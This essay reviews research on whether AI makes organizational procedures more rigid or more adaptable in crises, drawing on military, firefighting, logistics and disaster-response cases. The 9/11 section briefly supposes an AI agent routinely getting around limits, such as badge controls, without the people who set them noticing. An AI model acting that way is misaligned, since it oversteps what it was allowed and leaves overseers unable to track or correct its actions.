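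This would happen even if the system were fully transparent and nobody trusted it too much, so Lindsay's argument does not depend on the four obstacles. It applies especially to war, where an enemy has good reason to act in ways the data do not cover. But standardization also has benefits. Allison's point that a suitable procedure does better on average applies to the supply form, and an army might reasonably accept some failures on unusual requests in return for faster delivery of everything else. The danger is that the army will judge the form by how it performs in ordinary months and learn only in a crisis how much it had depended on the clerk.

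### What the written procedure leaves out

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that an organization typically gives an AI system the written procedure, while its staff work from the procedure plus "its exceptions, judgments, and repair history". One of their examples is a customer-service rule to show empathy to upset customers before discussing a solution. Experienced staff remember a customer who wanted only a refund figure and became angrier with each expression of sympathy. An AI system that has the rule without that memory will keep sympathizing, and managers will complain that it lacks common sense.

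The classic study of such knowledge is the anthropologist Julian Orr's account of Xerox's photocopier technicians, whom he was studying by 1984. *Talking about Machines* (Orr, 2016), first published in 1996, describes how much their success depended on talking to one another. According to Books in Progress, they solved the most baffling faults by discussion, and the most instructive part was the "war stories" they told about earlier repairs. These stories preserved cases that the official documentation had missed.

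A company that gave an AI system the repair manual would delegate the part of the job that the manual covers. This might work well for a long time, because most faults are ordinary. Problems would appear with faults that the manual's writers had not imagined, which is when technicians most needed the stories. Delegation could also leave technicians with fewer stories to tell each other, because they would see fewer machines if the system took the ordinary calls. Orr's evidence comes from everyday repairs at one company, so applying it to crises is an inference.

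Li and Zhao distinguish several things besides exceptions that a written procedure may lack. Staff may know which fact decides a case but not know that fact in the case before them. An instruction to escalate when the system can't tell what the customer needs is much clearer than one to send "complex cases" to a person, which leaves open what the person has to judge. Organizations also tend to respond to each failure by adding a prohibition, without asking whether the original rule overlooked something. This is perhaps the most direct way delegation could harden a procedure, since every incident leaves the system with less room to act and no better guidance on when the rule applies.

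They propose to record, next to each rule, a concrete case in which it failed and the one fact that made the difference. For the sympathy rule, that fact is whether the customer wants acknowledgment or a remedy. They also warn that if the record is permanent and names the people involved, staff may stop admitting to failures, and the organization would lose the knowledge it was trying to capture. For example, a technician might hesitate to tell a war story that could turn up in a performance review.

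The gap between manuals and practice existed before AI. New employees, like AI systems, are given the manual, but they then work beside people who know stories about how the work is done in practice.

### Hartzog and Silbey's broader claim

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, give the most sweeping version of this view in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean the rule of law, universities, a free press and democratic life generally. They define an institution as a set of shared norms and roles, such as medicine, which organizations such as hospitals put into practice. They value institutions above all for their ability to adapt within a framework of rules, and argue that AI erodes this ability even when used as its makers intended.

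Hartzog and Silbey argue that organizations lose expertise when they replace employees with software. When one employee takes over from another, know-how passes between them and the newcomer adjusts it to changed circumstances. Software ends that exchange, and the people who remain get less practice. Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI isolates people from one another, which weakens the mutual respect colleagues need to disagree productively. They cite a survey in which 42 percent of workers who had received careless AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less trustworthy. The survey measured opinions of colleagues, which relate indirectly to an institution's ability to adapt.

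Their argument about decisions is more relevant to rigidity. They write that AI removes the points at which people would otherwise reflect on a rule or contest it. If an insurer uses AI to decide which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn only that the cost of care has risen, and cannot challenge a rule they have not seen. Staff who no longer apply the rule themselves have no chance to notice that it works badly. Feldman and Pentland's research makes this more plausible, since they found that routines change through variations in how people perform them. A system that performs a step identically every time gives the organization fewer variations to learn from.

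Hartzog and Silbey add that an AI system cannot supply moral courage. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a warning that American missiles were on their way. He disobeyed orders by not reporting it to his superiors, and the warning turned out to be a system error. The case shows how valuable one person's departure from procedure can be, but not how often such departures help, because an officer who ignored a genuine warning would also have been breaking the rules on his own judgment.

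Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In his abstract, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they seem to compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to work. Actual courts, universities and newspapers often fall well short of that, and AI might repair some of their faults. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, but Perlman thinks they should have examined when AI would help.

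Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a journal where scholars discuss recent work they admire, highlights Perlman's example of people who have trouble getting legal help. For many of them, the realistic alternative to flawed AI assistance is no assistance, so comparing the AI with a competent lawyer is irrelevant. Horwitz sees the disagreement as partly about risk. Perlman wants to weigh harms against benefits, whereas Hartzog and Silbey can be read as arguing that the possible loss is too catastrophic and irreversible for ordinary weighing. Perlman disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had helped draft his reply, though nearly all the points were his own.

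Perlman's question is also worth asking of Erskine and Davis. A system that had gathered the scattered reports from Cuba sooner would have given Kennedy more time, even if nobody could fully explain how it ranked them. Britain's Iraq inquiry is also a demanding standard, since few government decisions receive years of scrutiny.

However, an organization that learns badly can still get worse at learning, so a low baseline does not refute a claim about the direction of change. The best evidence would compare how the same organizations reviewed and reformed their procedures before and after adopting AI. Neither Perlman nor the scholars he might be answering provide such a comparison.

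### From predictive models to language-model agents

Much of the case for this view is conceptual. Erskine and Davis describe their argument as preliminary and leave it for others to test, and Li and Zhao say the same of their method. Erskine and Davis also frame their argument around machine learning that predicts and diagnoses. Hartzog and Silbey explicitly include language models, but their claim that AI "can only look backwards" relies on a criticism of predictive AI by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that its predictions are good only if nothing else changes.

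This point about the past applies least well to language-model agents. When the economy changes, a bank may have to retrain the model that estimates defaults. But it can tell a language model in one sentence that a rule no longer applies, and the model can take this into account in its next answer. An agent with suitable tools can also look up current reports or run a test, so it is not limited to its training data. Its training still influences which responses it produces most readily, and it may mistake a strange case for a familiar one. Experiments on exceptions can measure how often that happens.

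Opacity is a smaller problem in some respects. An AI agent can log its actions and give reasons in ordinary language, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer. Investigators can also rerun the same model with one fact changed to see whether its recommendation changes, which no inquiry could do with a cabinet of ministers. Rerunning the model is possible only if the organization arranged before the crisis to keep the exact version of the model and everything it was given at the time.

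The arguments about deliberation and deference apply at least as strongly to AI agents. An agent that carries out ten steps in a row may bypass everyone who used to review the file between steps. An organization can also cut the time for checking an agent's work as easily as it can cut the time for checking a forecast.

Lindsay's argument needs some adjustment because language models can read requests in people's own words, so the army in the earlier illustration might not need its form. But organizations still have reasons to standardize the steps an agent follows. A company that has to prove to an auditor that it followed a procedure might release the steps to an agent one at a time, and accept the small loss of accuracy that Schabert and Peters found when they did this with the more capable models.

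The gap between written procedures and actual practice may be wider for language models than for the older systems. A predictive model trained on records of what technicians did could pick up some of their unwritten exceptions, because those exceptions affected the records. A language model given only the manual has no information about local practice. Its general knowledge of how people handle similar work may fill part of the gap, and a company could also give it repair notes and old messages. It would still lack whatever the technicians told each other in person.

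Hartzog and Silbey's point about dissent depends largely on how much authority an organization gives its agents. A language model can object to an instruction or report that a warning looks false, but this achieves little if the procedure passes the warning on anyway. Petrov's doubts mattered because the warning had to go through him to reach his superiors.

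## The view that AI makes procedures adaptable

Other researchers expect AI to make procedures more adaptable. Their case is strongest for language-model agents, which can change their next step in response to a fact the procedure doesn't cover, such as a collapsed bridge. An organization with such agents would have more responses ready at short notice and could revise a plan with less effort when circumstances changed. A leader who asked for something the staff had not prepared, as Wilhelm did in 1914, would be less likely to be told that it was impossible.

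### A script and an agent compared

A fixed script has branches only for the cases its writer foresaw. Each yes-or-no circumstance, such as whether a port is open or whether the cargo needs refrigeration, can double the number of possible cases, so ten circumstances can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Staff could not learn a procedure with that many branches, so procedure writers usually cover a few common cases and send the rest to a supervisor.

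Suppose a company supplies insulin to hospitals on a country's south coast, and all of it arrives through one port. A storm closes the port while a ship is on its way, and also washes out a bridge on the road from the nearest alternative port. The hospitals have enough insulin for four days. The company has a written procedure for a closed port, but no one planned for losing the bridge as well.

| Step | Fixed script | AI agent with access to company records |
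|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The closure notice triggers the "port closed" branch. | The agent reads the notice, checks road reports and finds the washed-out bridge. |
| Decide what is urgent | The script treats all cargo alike. | The agent compares the cargo with hospital stocks and finds that insulin will run out in four days. |
| Find a response | Divert the ship to the alternative port and send trucks from there. | The agent searches past cases and finds that, after a warehouse fire, the company supplied one region from another's warehouse. |
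| Check the timing | The script has no such step. The diversion takes six days: one at sea, two waiting to unload and three on a detour. | A truck from the northern warehouse takes two days. That warehouse has twelve days' stock and can spare half. |
| Carry it out | Staff tell the hospitals to expect a delay. | The agent orders the transfer, diverts the ship anyway, and sends part of the cargo north to refill the warehouse on day four. |

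The agent combined two routines the company already had, diverting ships and moving stock between warehouses. An experienced logistics manager might have thought of the same plan, but could not have done so for forty shipments in an afternoon. An agent that can search quickly through the many combinations Bendor and Hammond had in mind would make more of them usable in a crisis.

Plans also become easier to revise. If the northern warehouse turns out to have less stock than its records show, the agent can work out a new plan in minutes. Software could now do most of the recalculation that made the railway plans of 1914 so hard to change, though it could not bring back trains that had already left.

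An agent also cannot transfer stock that does not exist. If the company had spent the previous year using AI to trim its warehouses to four days' stock, the agent would have had better information about the shortage but no way to fix it. In a policy brief collected in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Neil Renic, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, warns that just-in-time supply chains broke down during the Covid-19 pandemic and argues that decisions about war need some slack as well.

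The plan also needs the consent of the northern warehouse's manager, who would give up half the stock because of a storm elsewhere. In Nelson and Winter's view, routines settle disputes, so an agent that recombines routines may reopen them.

Some experts doubt that AI could adapt procedures to an unfamiliar case. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, told Breaking Defense (2025) that AI systems "are terrible at adapting to novelty", and that he would expect one to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis. His general claim is out of date, since AI agents now do a good deal of work that they weren't specifically trained for. At some companies, for example, they diagnose failures in running computer services. His point about nuclear crises holds up better. There has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, so nobody has a record to check an AI system's advice against.

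### Seeing an adversary's fear

In a crisis between states, finding a better option often depends on understanding why the other side is acting as it is. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, two scholars of international relations, suggest in their brief for Erskine's collection that AI could help with this. They start from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make a rival feel less secure. A leader with what they call security dilemma sensibility recognizes that the rival may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have helped cause it. Wheeler and Holmes think AI could search historical and current data for patterns that analysts overlook, and so correct misperceptions before leaders act on them.

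They explore the idea through thought experiments about the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials may have feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. The NATO officers taking part knew it was an exercise, so they had little reason to wonder how it looked from Moscow. An AI system could have assessed this routinely, for example by comparing Soviet reactions with those to earlier exercises and reporting that something was different this time.

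In 1962 Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, did this job by telling Kennedy that Khrushchev might back down if he could claim to have saved Cuba from invasion. AI would presumably add most where a leader has no such adviser or doesn't listen to one, though the second problem is harder to solve with software.

Wheeler and Holmes do not want AI to replace people like Thompson. They warn that relying too much on AI could depersonalize diplomacy, because leaders often build trust face to face. According to *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, Scimex's summary of their paper, AI can interpret data and suggest actions but cannot experience fear or trust.

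*GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026) argues that systems able to simulate an adversary's intentions may have the opposite effect. A vivid simulation of escalation can make a remote danger feel likely and an ambiguous move look hostile, so that leaders see fewer options. The article illustrates this with fictional scenarios, and Wheeler and Holmes rely on thought experiments, so neither side has shown which effect is larger. The result probably depends a lot on what staff ask for. If they request the five most likely ways the enemy could attack, the system will list five attacks, even though it could also list five reasons why the enemy might be frightened.

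*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes an arrangement in which separate models would map the steps of an escalation, estimate military effectiveness, represent the adversary's perceptions and look for ways to end the conflict. The last two subjects would then at least not depend on somebody remembering to raise them.

### Different mistakes and different skills

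Osonde Osoba, who studies military institutions as complex adaptive systems, argues in Erskine's collection that teams of people and machines have a useful cognitive diversity. People and machines process information differently, so one may notice what the other misses.

As with a series of human reviewers, the benefit depends on the analyst and the model making independent mistakes, which is unlikely if the model learned from the analyst's old reports. Diversity also creates more false alarms for someone to check. If an analyst and a model each independently raise a false alarm on 10 percent of quiet days, at least one of them will do so on 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent of those days.

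Osoba adds that an enemy could exploit the same diversity to poison the flow of information. Organizations may also end up with less diversity than they expect, for instance if several departments buy the same model. Their systems would then agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, raise the reverse problem. The United States has 18 intelligence organizations, many of them rivals, and each may develop its own AI tools. A president could then receive conflicting recommendations during a crisis. The same article summarizes the philosopher Karina Vold's more hopeful view that AI could narrow down and rank possible courses of action, help commanders visualize a situation and offset the effects of fatigue. Some narrowing is necessary, because a leader with an hour to decide cannot use sixty options. But Erskine and Davis expect untried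 options to disappear during ranking, so a larger repertoire may not reach the leader.

Osoba is also less alarmed than many by deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. He calls it the flip side of beneficial specialization. For example, according to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, pilots of early aircraft had to work continuously to keep the plane stable, until hydraulics and then autopilots changed the job. Few people would want to reverse that change. In the port example, staff who no longer rebook trucks by hand could spend the time getting to know the hospitals' needs. That is a good exchange as long as they never have to rebook the trucks themselves, or can still do it when they must.

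### Replaying two crises with an imaginary aid

Russ Berkoff, a US Army major, tried to work out what AI would have changed in the Cuban missile crisis and the Yom Kippur War of 1973, which began when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. His master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Berkoff, 1997), covers individuals (Kennedy and Henry Kissinger), the groups of advisers around them, and two organizations, the Navy in 1962 and the CIA in 1973. At each level he identified what had helped decisions and what had hindered them.

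Berkoff then asked how a hypothetical AI aid would have affected particular decisions, including the ExCom's timetable for action, its neglect of contingency plans, the Navy's placement of the blockade line and Kissinger's delay in resupplying Israel. He concluded that AI would have strengthened the helpful factors and reduced the obstacles.

Berkoff's conclusion depends heavily on his assumptions. No such system existed, and he specified that his would reason, teach itself and draw on a global network of knowledge. It is hard to see how an adviser with those abilities could fail to help. He also said that one of his aims was to persuade officials to fund such systems. He was modest in one respect, since he asked the software for an 80 percent solution, about what he would expect from a person.

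More generally, counterfactual replays can suggest which options a better-informed organization would have had, but not which it would have chosen. In the missile crisis, Kennedy stayed with the blockade even after the smaller air strike had become an option again. An AI aid that corrected the Air Force's estimate on the first day might have changed the outcome, but not necessarily for the better, since the president and most of his advisers then favored a strike. Replays also carry over any mistakes in the historical record. Berkoff, for example, wrote eleven years before Dobbs published the true positions of the Soviet ships.

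He also argues, more practically, that AI with perfect recall could carry experience from one president to the next. Each new administration tends to reinvent the way it makes decisions, which he considers slow and risky. The inherited experience would give a team that had never managed a crisis more ways to respond, though a new president might also inherit the previous team's assumptions.

### The CSIS crisis games

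CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports an experiment in which the Washington think tank held two tabletop games in early 2023. The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided them into groups whose briefings differed only in the intelligence on Purple's AI. Some players knew how its capabilities compared with their own, and the others did not. The organizers had secretly fixed Purple's moves in advance so that the crisis would escalate over three rounds, from a standoff to limited missile strikes and then to widespread conventional attacks.

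The groups did not differ significantly in most respects. Both mixed diplomacy with economic, military and information measures, and both rated the risk of nuclear escalation about the same. The exception was the third round, when players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes that left room to de-escalate, while those who did not know responded more aggressively, though without nuclear weapons. There was a hint of the same pattern in the first round, when the informed players chose the mildest kind of signal ten times and the others four times.

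CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilize a crisis as to destabilize it. Its game is weak evidence for this, because with only 29 players it could easily have missed a real difference. The players also discussed their choices in groups, so those choices were not independent.

No AI advised the players, so the games tested how people act when they know more about a rival's systems, not whether AI makes procedures adaptable. The results offer some indirect support for Wheeler and Holmes, because players who understood their opponent better showed more restraint. But they don't show whether AI widens the range of available responses. Players chose from a menu of 24 responses, which made the statistics manageable but prevented anyone from devising a new one.

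### Adapting before and during a war

Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, focuses on how armies change their routines over weeks and months. His early 2025 speech, *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era*, breaks adaptation into five tasks. An army has to monitor its surroundings, judge what works there, make changes, retain and share what it learns, and measure whether the changes helped. Ryan thinks AI could improve all five, but only if armies build the habit of adapting in peacetime.

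Suppose a drone unit finds one morning that a new kind of jamming cuts its control link. Its report would normally pass through several headquarters. An AI system could match the report with similar ones from six other units, identify a workaround that one of them had found, and send it to every unit by evening. Speed matters because, according to research Ryan cites, an innovation cycle in the war in Ukraine takes between a week and about three months. The machines also have to be easy to change, and the Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* argues that armies must design adaptability into their robots from the outset.

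Ryan's view seems to contradict that of Erskine and Davis, who expect AI to weaken institutional learning. Feedback may explain the difference. A drone crew finds out within days whether a workaround succeeds, whereas a government rarely decides to start a war and never finds out what would have happened otherwise. The same state could therefore get faster at modifying drones while getting worse at reviewing its decision to go to war.

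Ryan warns that an enemy might corrupt the data so that an army adapted in the wrong direction without noticing, and he recommends that Australia and its allies try to disrupt their adversaries' learning in similar ways. He also discusses the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Israeli intelligence analysts had warned of the attack, and critics he cites say their superiors ignored them because the algorithmic assessments disagreed. If the critics are right, Israel had the cognitive diversity that Osoba values, but the superiors took the disagreement as a reason to dismiss the analysts rather than to look more closely.

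Ryan also limits his own claim more than most critics do. He writes in his brief for Erskine's collection that success "will be almost entirely driven by human decision-making, processes and culture". *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly treats psychology and organizational behavior as more important to nuclear risk than the technology.

As Ryan describes the Russian army, commanders who report a failure risk replacement or punishment, so honest reports are scarce. An AI system that collected reports from such an army would mostly spread false ones faster. Slow approval can be just as much of an obstacle, because a workaround that reaches every drone unit by evening is of little use if the units must wait until the following month for a committee to authorize it. Ryan wants fewer senior committees, more decisions by junior officers and a clear statement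 of which failures are acceptable. An army could make all of these changes without AI.

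## The view that organizational design decides the outcome

Ryan's reforms concern who may decide and which failures an army will accept. On the third view, arrangements like these largely determine whether AI makes a procedure more rigid or more adaptable. The same system could do either, depending on who may depart from the procedure, how much spare time and equipment the organization keeps, and what its people have practiced. Most of the evidence comes from factories, fire crews and disaster response before AI agents existed, so applying it to AI requires a further inference.

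### Rules that help and rules that police

By the 1990s, some studies had linked written rules to employee stress, absence and feelings of powerlessness, while others had linked them to clearer responsibilities and greater satisfaction. Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, suggested that researchers had measured how many rules a workplace had but neglected what kind they were. Adler and Borys distinguished enabling rules, which help people do the job and recover when something goes wrong, from coercive rules, which exist to extract effort and compliance from people whom managers do not trust.

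Adler and Borys took the distinction from the design of machines, and their main example is the Xerox photocopier. During the 1970s the copiers became so complicated that users often walked away from a paper jam. Xerox's engineers had long wanted a machine that required no intelligence from its user, and the company once ran a television commercial in which a monkey made copies. Xerox eventually gave up that goal and redesigned the copiers so that users could see how they worked, with the parts anyone could handle at the front and the technicians' parts further back. Even if jams were as frequent as before, they mattered less because users could clear them.

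Enabling procedures resemble the redesigned copier. People who follow them can fix a breakdown themselves, know the reason for each step, understand how their task fits into the wider operation, and have some discretion over how to proceed. At one company Adler and Borys studied, engineers wrote the quality procedures and workers had to sign them like a contract. Nobody explained the reasons, and workers secretly found ways around the rules. NUMMI, a car plant in California that used Toyota's methods, also had very detailed procedures, but workers timed their own jobs and wrote the methods with their supervisors. The plant treated any departure from a method as a sign that either the worker needed training or the method needed revision.

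An AI agent could fit into either kind of workplace. Suppose two hospitals use the same agent to schedule their operating rooms. The first has a rigid procedure in which nurses cannot change the schedule and requests for changes go to a software team that works on weekdays. If a bus crashes on a Saturday night, those requests wait until Monday. The second has an adaptable procedure in which the agent gives a reason for each assignment and the nurse in charge can move a patient immediately. Managers review these changes every month to see whether the agent needs new instructions.

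However, Adler and Borys set out to explain employees' attitudes, and a procedure that staff like could still fail in an emergency. The two types are also hard to separate. Adler later argued in *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy* that employees typically experience bureaucracy as enabling and coercive at once. The second hospital can learn from its record of changes, but a manager could also use the record to discipline a nurse who overrides the agent too often.

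### The crew at Mann Gulch

On August 5, 1949, fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote areas, landed near a fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, where a ranger was already at work. Their radio smashed because its parachute did not open. The men expected a "10:00 fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Karl Weick (1993) used what happened next to ask why organizations fall apart.

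The foreman, Wagner Dodge, normally led from the front. His second in command, William Hellman, walked at the back, where he repeated orders and checked that the men had understood them. Dodge went off to scout and then to eat, and told Hellman to lead the crew toward the river. The line stretched out, with nobody at the back to relay orders. Dodge returned at 5:40 p.m. and soon saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead. He turned the crew uphill through tall grass, but flames 30 feet high were moving toward them at 610 feet a minute.

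Dodge shouted to the men to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in front of them and told them to lie down in its ashes, where there would be nothing left for the main fire to burn. It looked to the crew as if he had gone mad, and they all ran for the ridge. Thirteen men died. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others, who had stayed together, escaped through a crevice at the top.

Dodge had apparently never heard of an escape fire, but he knew that a fire needs fuel. The Forest Service's guidelines for emergencies told firefighters to start a backfire if they could, to make for a ridge where the fuel was thinner, to turn into the fire and work through it, and to choose for themselves where the fire would hit them. Weick shows that the escape fire fits all four, "if we stretch a bit". Such invention is unusual, because people under pressure tend to fall back on their most practiced responses.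 *Using Social Science to Understand and Improve Wildland Fire Organizations* (Larson, Wright and colleagues, 2007) summarizes research that found a similar tendency, called threat rigidity, in groups and whole organizations.

The organization failed to improvise, although one man succeeded. Weick argues that the crew lost its roles and its understanding of the situation together, and that each loss made the other worse. The men could not check what an order meant, and once they had dropped their tools they were hardly a fire crew, so they had little reason to obey a foreman. Weick thinks a group is less likely to collapse if its members can improvise and take over one another's roles, if they hold their knowledge with some doubt, and if they speak honestly to people who will listen. At Tenerife airport in 1977, a copilot strongly suspected that another airliner was on the runway ahead, but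 said nothing when his captain began to take off.

Weick's account of what the crew was thinking is partly guesswork, since most of those who refused the order died within minutes. He relied on a book by Norman Maclean, who began collecting documents in 1976, long after Dodge's death. A crew can also die even if it stays together. In 2013, 19 members of a single experienced crew died side by side in a fire at Yarnell Hill, Arizona. Because of that fire, Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) returned to Weick's ideas in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*.

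Mann Gulch is still a useful warning for anyone who expects AI to widen an organization's range of responses. An agent might find an unfamiliar but correct plan, like the insulin transfer from the northern warehouse, and staff might reject it as the crew rejected Dodge's fire. There may be no time to explain the plan during a crisis, so the best time to prepare staff is beforehand. After Mann Gulch, the Forest Service taught its firefighters about the escape fire. Trust is a less reliable remedy with AI, because staff who trust an agent enough to follow a strange but correct plan may also follow a disastrous one.

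### Strict roles that people can rearrange

American fire services run large responses through the incident command system, which looks very bureaucratic. It has a commander, standard sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance, defined duties, and a clear chain of command. Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, studied how one fire department used the system and found that it produced very flexible organizations.

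The first officer to reach a fire takes command and does every job until someone else arrives to do it. As more crews come, the commander creates positions and fills them, and a more senior officer may take over. Firefighters searching a building may switch to handling hoses. If the building becomes unsafe, the commander can pull everyone out, reassess, and send them back in under a different structure. Authority can also shift informally to whoever knows most about a particular hazard, such as a chemical tank, without anyone changing rank. Crews may depart from standard methods as long as they do not endanger others or work against the commander's plan.

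This suggests a way around Allison's claim that organizations cannot substantially change a program during a crisis. Fire departments rehearse reorganizing, so it is one of their routines. It works because everyone knows the roles well enough to move between them, and because members keep one another informed about what is happening.

Results elsewhere have been mixed. The federal government made incident command its preferred approach to all kinds of emergencies, but the system seemed to fail in the response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Moynihan notes in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* that none of the official reviews afterward questioned whether the approach was basically sound. *A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (2016) attributes the conflicting verdicts to the scale of the disasters, how people implemented the system, and disagreement over what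 kind of system it is. These explanations are reasonable, but a supporter can always blame a failure on poor implementation.

Looser rules can also make dissent harder. In the 2000s the Forest Service began to replace some binding safety rules with principles that left more to judgment. Jahn (2018) examined 12 years of documents about this change and accounts from 37 firefighters, and found that the new approach made decisions more flexible but dissent more difficult. One likely reason is that a firefighter can refuse an assignment that seems too dangerous more easily by pointing to a rule than by disputing a supervisor's judgment. Employees who object to an AI agent's plan could face the same difficulty.

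### Improvising after September 11

The Coast Guard estimated that boats carried about 500,000 people out of lower Manhattan after the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001. Nobody had planned an evacuation on that scale. In *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, Kendra and Wachtendorf drew on more than 750 hours of observation by a research team that arrived within two days. They found that much of what looked new was familiar work in new combinations. Ferry crews carried passengers, as they did every day. One Coast Guard officer described the operation as an extension of a search-and-rescue plan written for events such as a ferry accident.

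The Coast Guard also let its inspectors at the docks decide when a vessel could exceed the passenger limit on its certificate. A captain who obeyed the limit would have left people behind. This worked because the inspectors knew enough about boats to judge how many people each could safely take, whereas untrained volunteers with the same authority might have sunk one.

Luck and spare capacity helped too. The city's emergency operations center was in a building that collapsed that day. Officials eventually rebuilt it at Pier 92, a cruise-ship terminal they had reserved for a bioterrorism exercise on September 12. Students, professors, city staff and a software company then built a mapping service there, which grew until it had its own customer desk.

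Improvisation by one group could create problems for another. Officials limited the number of access badges for contractors, and one supervisor received about 20 when the job needed more people. He sent in 20 workers, had one bring all the badges out, and used them to admit the rest in groups. The workers repaired the building, but security staff could no longer use the badges to tell how many people were inside a dangerous area. An AI agent that is good at getting around obstacles could bypass limits this way much more often, and the people who set the limits might not find out.

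Kendra and Wachtendorf conclude that planning and creativity work together, because a plan keeps some things stable while people change others. Their evidence supports this, though they chose their main examples from a response that largely succeeded. It is harder to learn how often similar improvisation made things worse.

### Perrow's objection and the reply

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which Sagan applied to nuclear weapons, implies that good design cannot make some systems safe. Perrow argued that complexity and tight coupling make opposite demands on an organization. When parts of a complex system interact unexpectedly, the people closest to the problem need freedom to investigate and act. In a tightly coupled system, a failure can spread within seconds, so they need to carry out a fixed response immediately, which favors central control. An organization whose system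 is both complex and tightly coupled needs both arrangements at once, which Perrow thought was impossible.

The more optimistic theory that Sagan set against Perrow's came largely from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began this research in the mid-1980s, and that Weick soon joined them. They studied organizations that ran hazardous systems with very few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In their account, these organizations alternate between the two arrangements. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations decisions move to whoever has the relevant knowledge, and even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. Larson and colleagues summarize a study of American nuclear submarines that found a similar mixture of strict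 command, long training, and crew members who monitored and criticized one another.

Neither theory is easy to refute. If an organization goes decades without a disaster, Perrow's supporters can say that it has been lucky. If it has one, his opponents can say that it had stopped being highly reliable. The Berkeley cases do show that strict procedures and local discretion can coexist in dangerous work, which matters most for the third view. But a carrier crew trains constantly and has many people watching the same deck, and a company that buys AI to reduce its staff is moving away from those conditions. Perrow's argument also points to a limit that good management cannot remove, because authority to depart from a procedure does not help someone who has no time to use it.

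### Applying the view to AI

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply similar reasoning to AI that operates robots and other physical equipment in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and transport. They argue that neither AI nor human judgment is sufficient alone in a crisis. When conditions fall outside its training, an AI system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. People are better at interpreting an unfamiliar situation and weighing what matters, but stress and too much information narrow their attention and make them less tolerant of complexity. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore recommend dividing work between AI and people differently for different tasks.

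| Arrangement | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Build in safety limits and fallbacks beforehand | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Supervise, and step in if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve a consequential action before it happens | Restoring service after a failure |
| Human in command | Set the goals, the limits and the thresholds for escalation | Large-scale failures and unexpected crises |

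An organization may use several of these arrangements at once or switch between them. Switching is probably the hardest part, since someone has to notice that an ordinary problem has become a crisis. Waymo's confirmation step put a human in the loop for a consequential action, as the table suggests, and it worked until too many cars requested confirmation at once. At 5 p.m., the company needed a quick way to recognize that the arrangement no longer suited the situation. Putting humans in command also has a weakness in the cases for which Sharma and Pursiainen recommend it, because people set the limits in advance and must be able to revise them during the crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen call for simulations and exercises to prepare operators. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test whether infrastructure that follows the table copes better.

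Thomas Herrmann, who studies work at the University of Bochum in Germany, looks at the organization around the person who supervises the AI. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses two case studies to derive ten patterns for organizing predictive maintenance, in which AI forecasts when machines will need repair. Herrmann presents the patterns as possible variations and says that no single solution is best. He uses the phrase "keeping the organization in the loop" to mean that specialists interpret the AI's output together, adapt their workflows and refine the rules by which the system improves.

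For example, one factory might automatically turn every forecast into a repair order. Another might have a machine operator, a mechanic and a data specialist meet each week to discuss the doubtful forecasts. They might discover that half the false alarms come from a sensor mounted too close to a hot pipe. These meetings take staff time and on most days produce little benefit. But when a machine fails in a way that is new to the AI, the second factory has three people who understand both the machine and the system and are used to working together.

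Herrmann also explains why a design on paper may have little effect. Managers' regulations matter only to the extent that they become part of everyday practice, which develops largely through conventions and informal conversation. A manual may allow any technician to reject a forecast, but few will do so if their colleagues regard it as a waste of time. He describes a choice between using only AI that has proved highly reliable and using less reliable AI under strict human oversight. The second option gives people a reason to keep using and developing their knowledge, but whether that is worth the extra errors presumably depends on how much harm an error does.

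### What the view predicts

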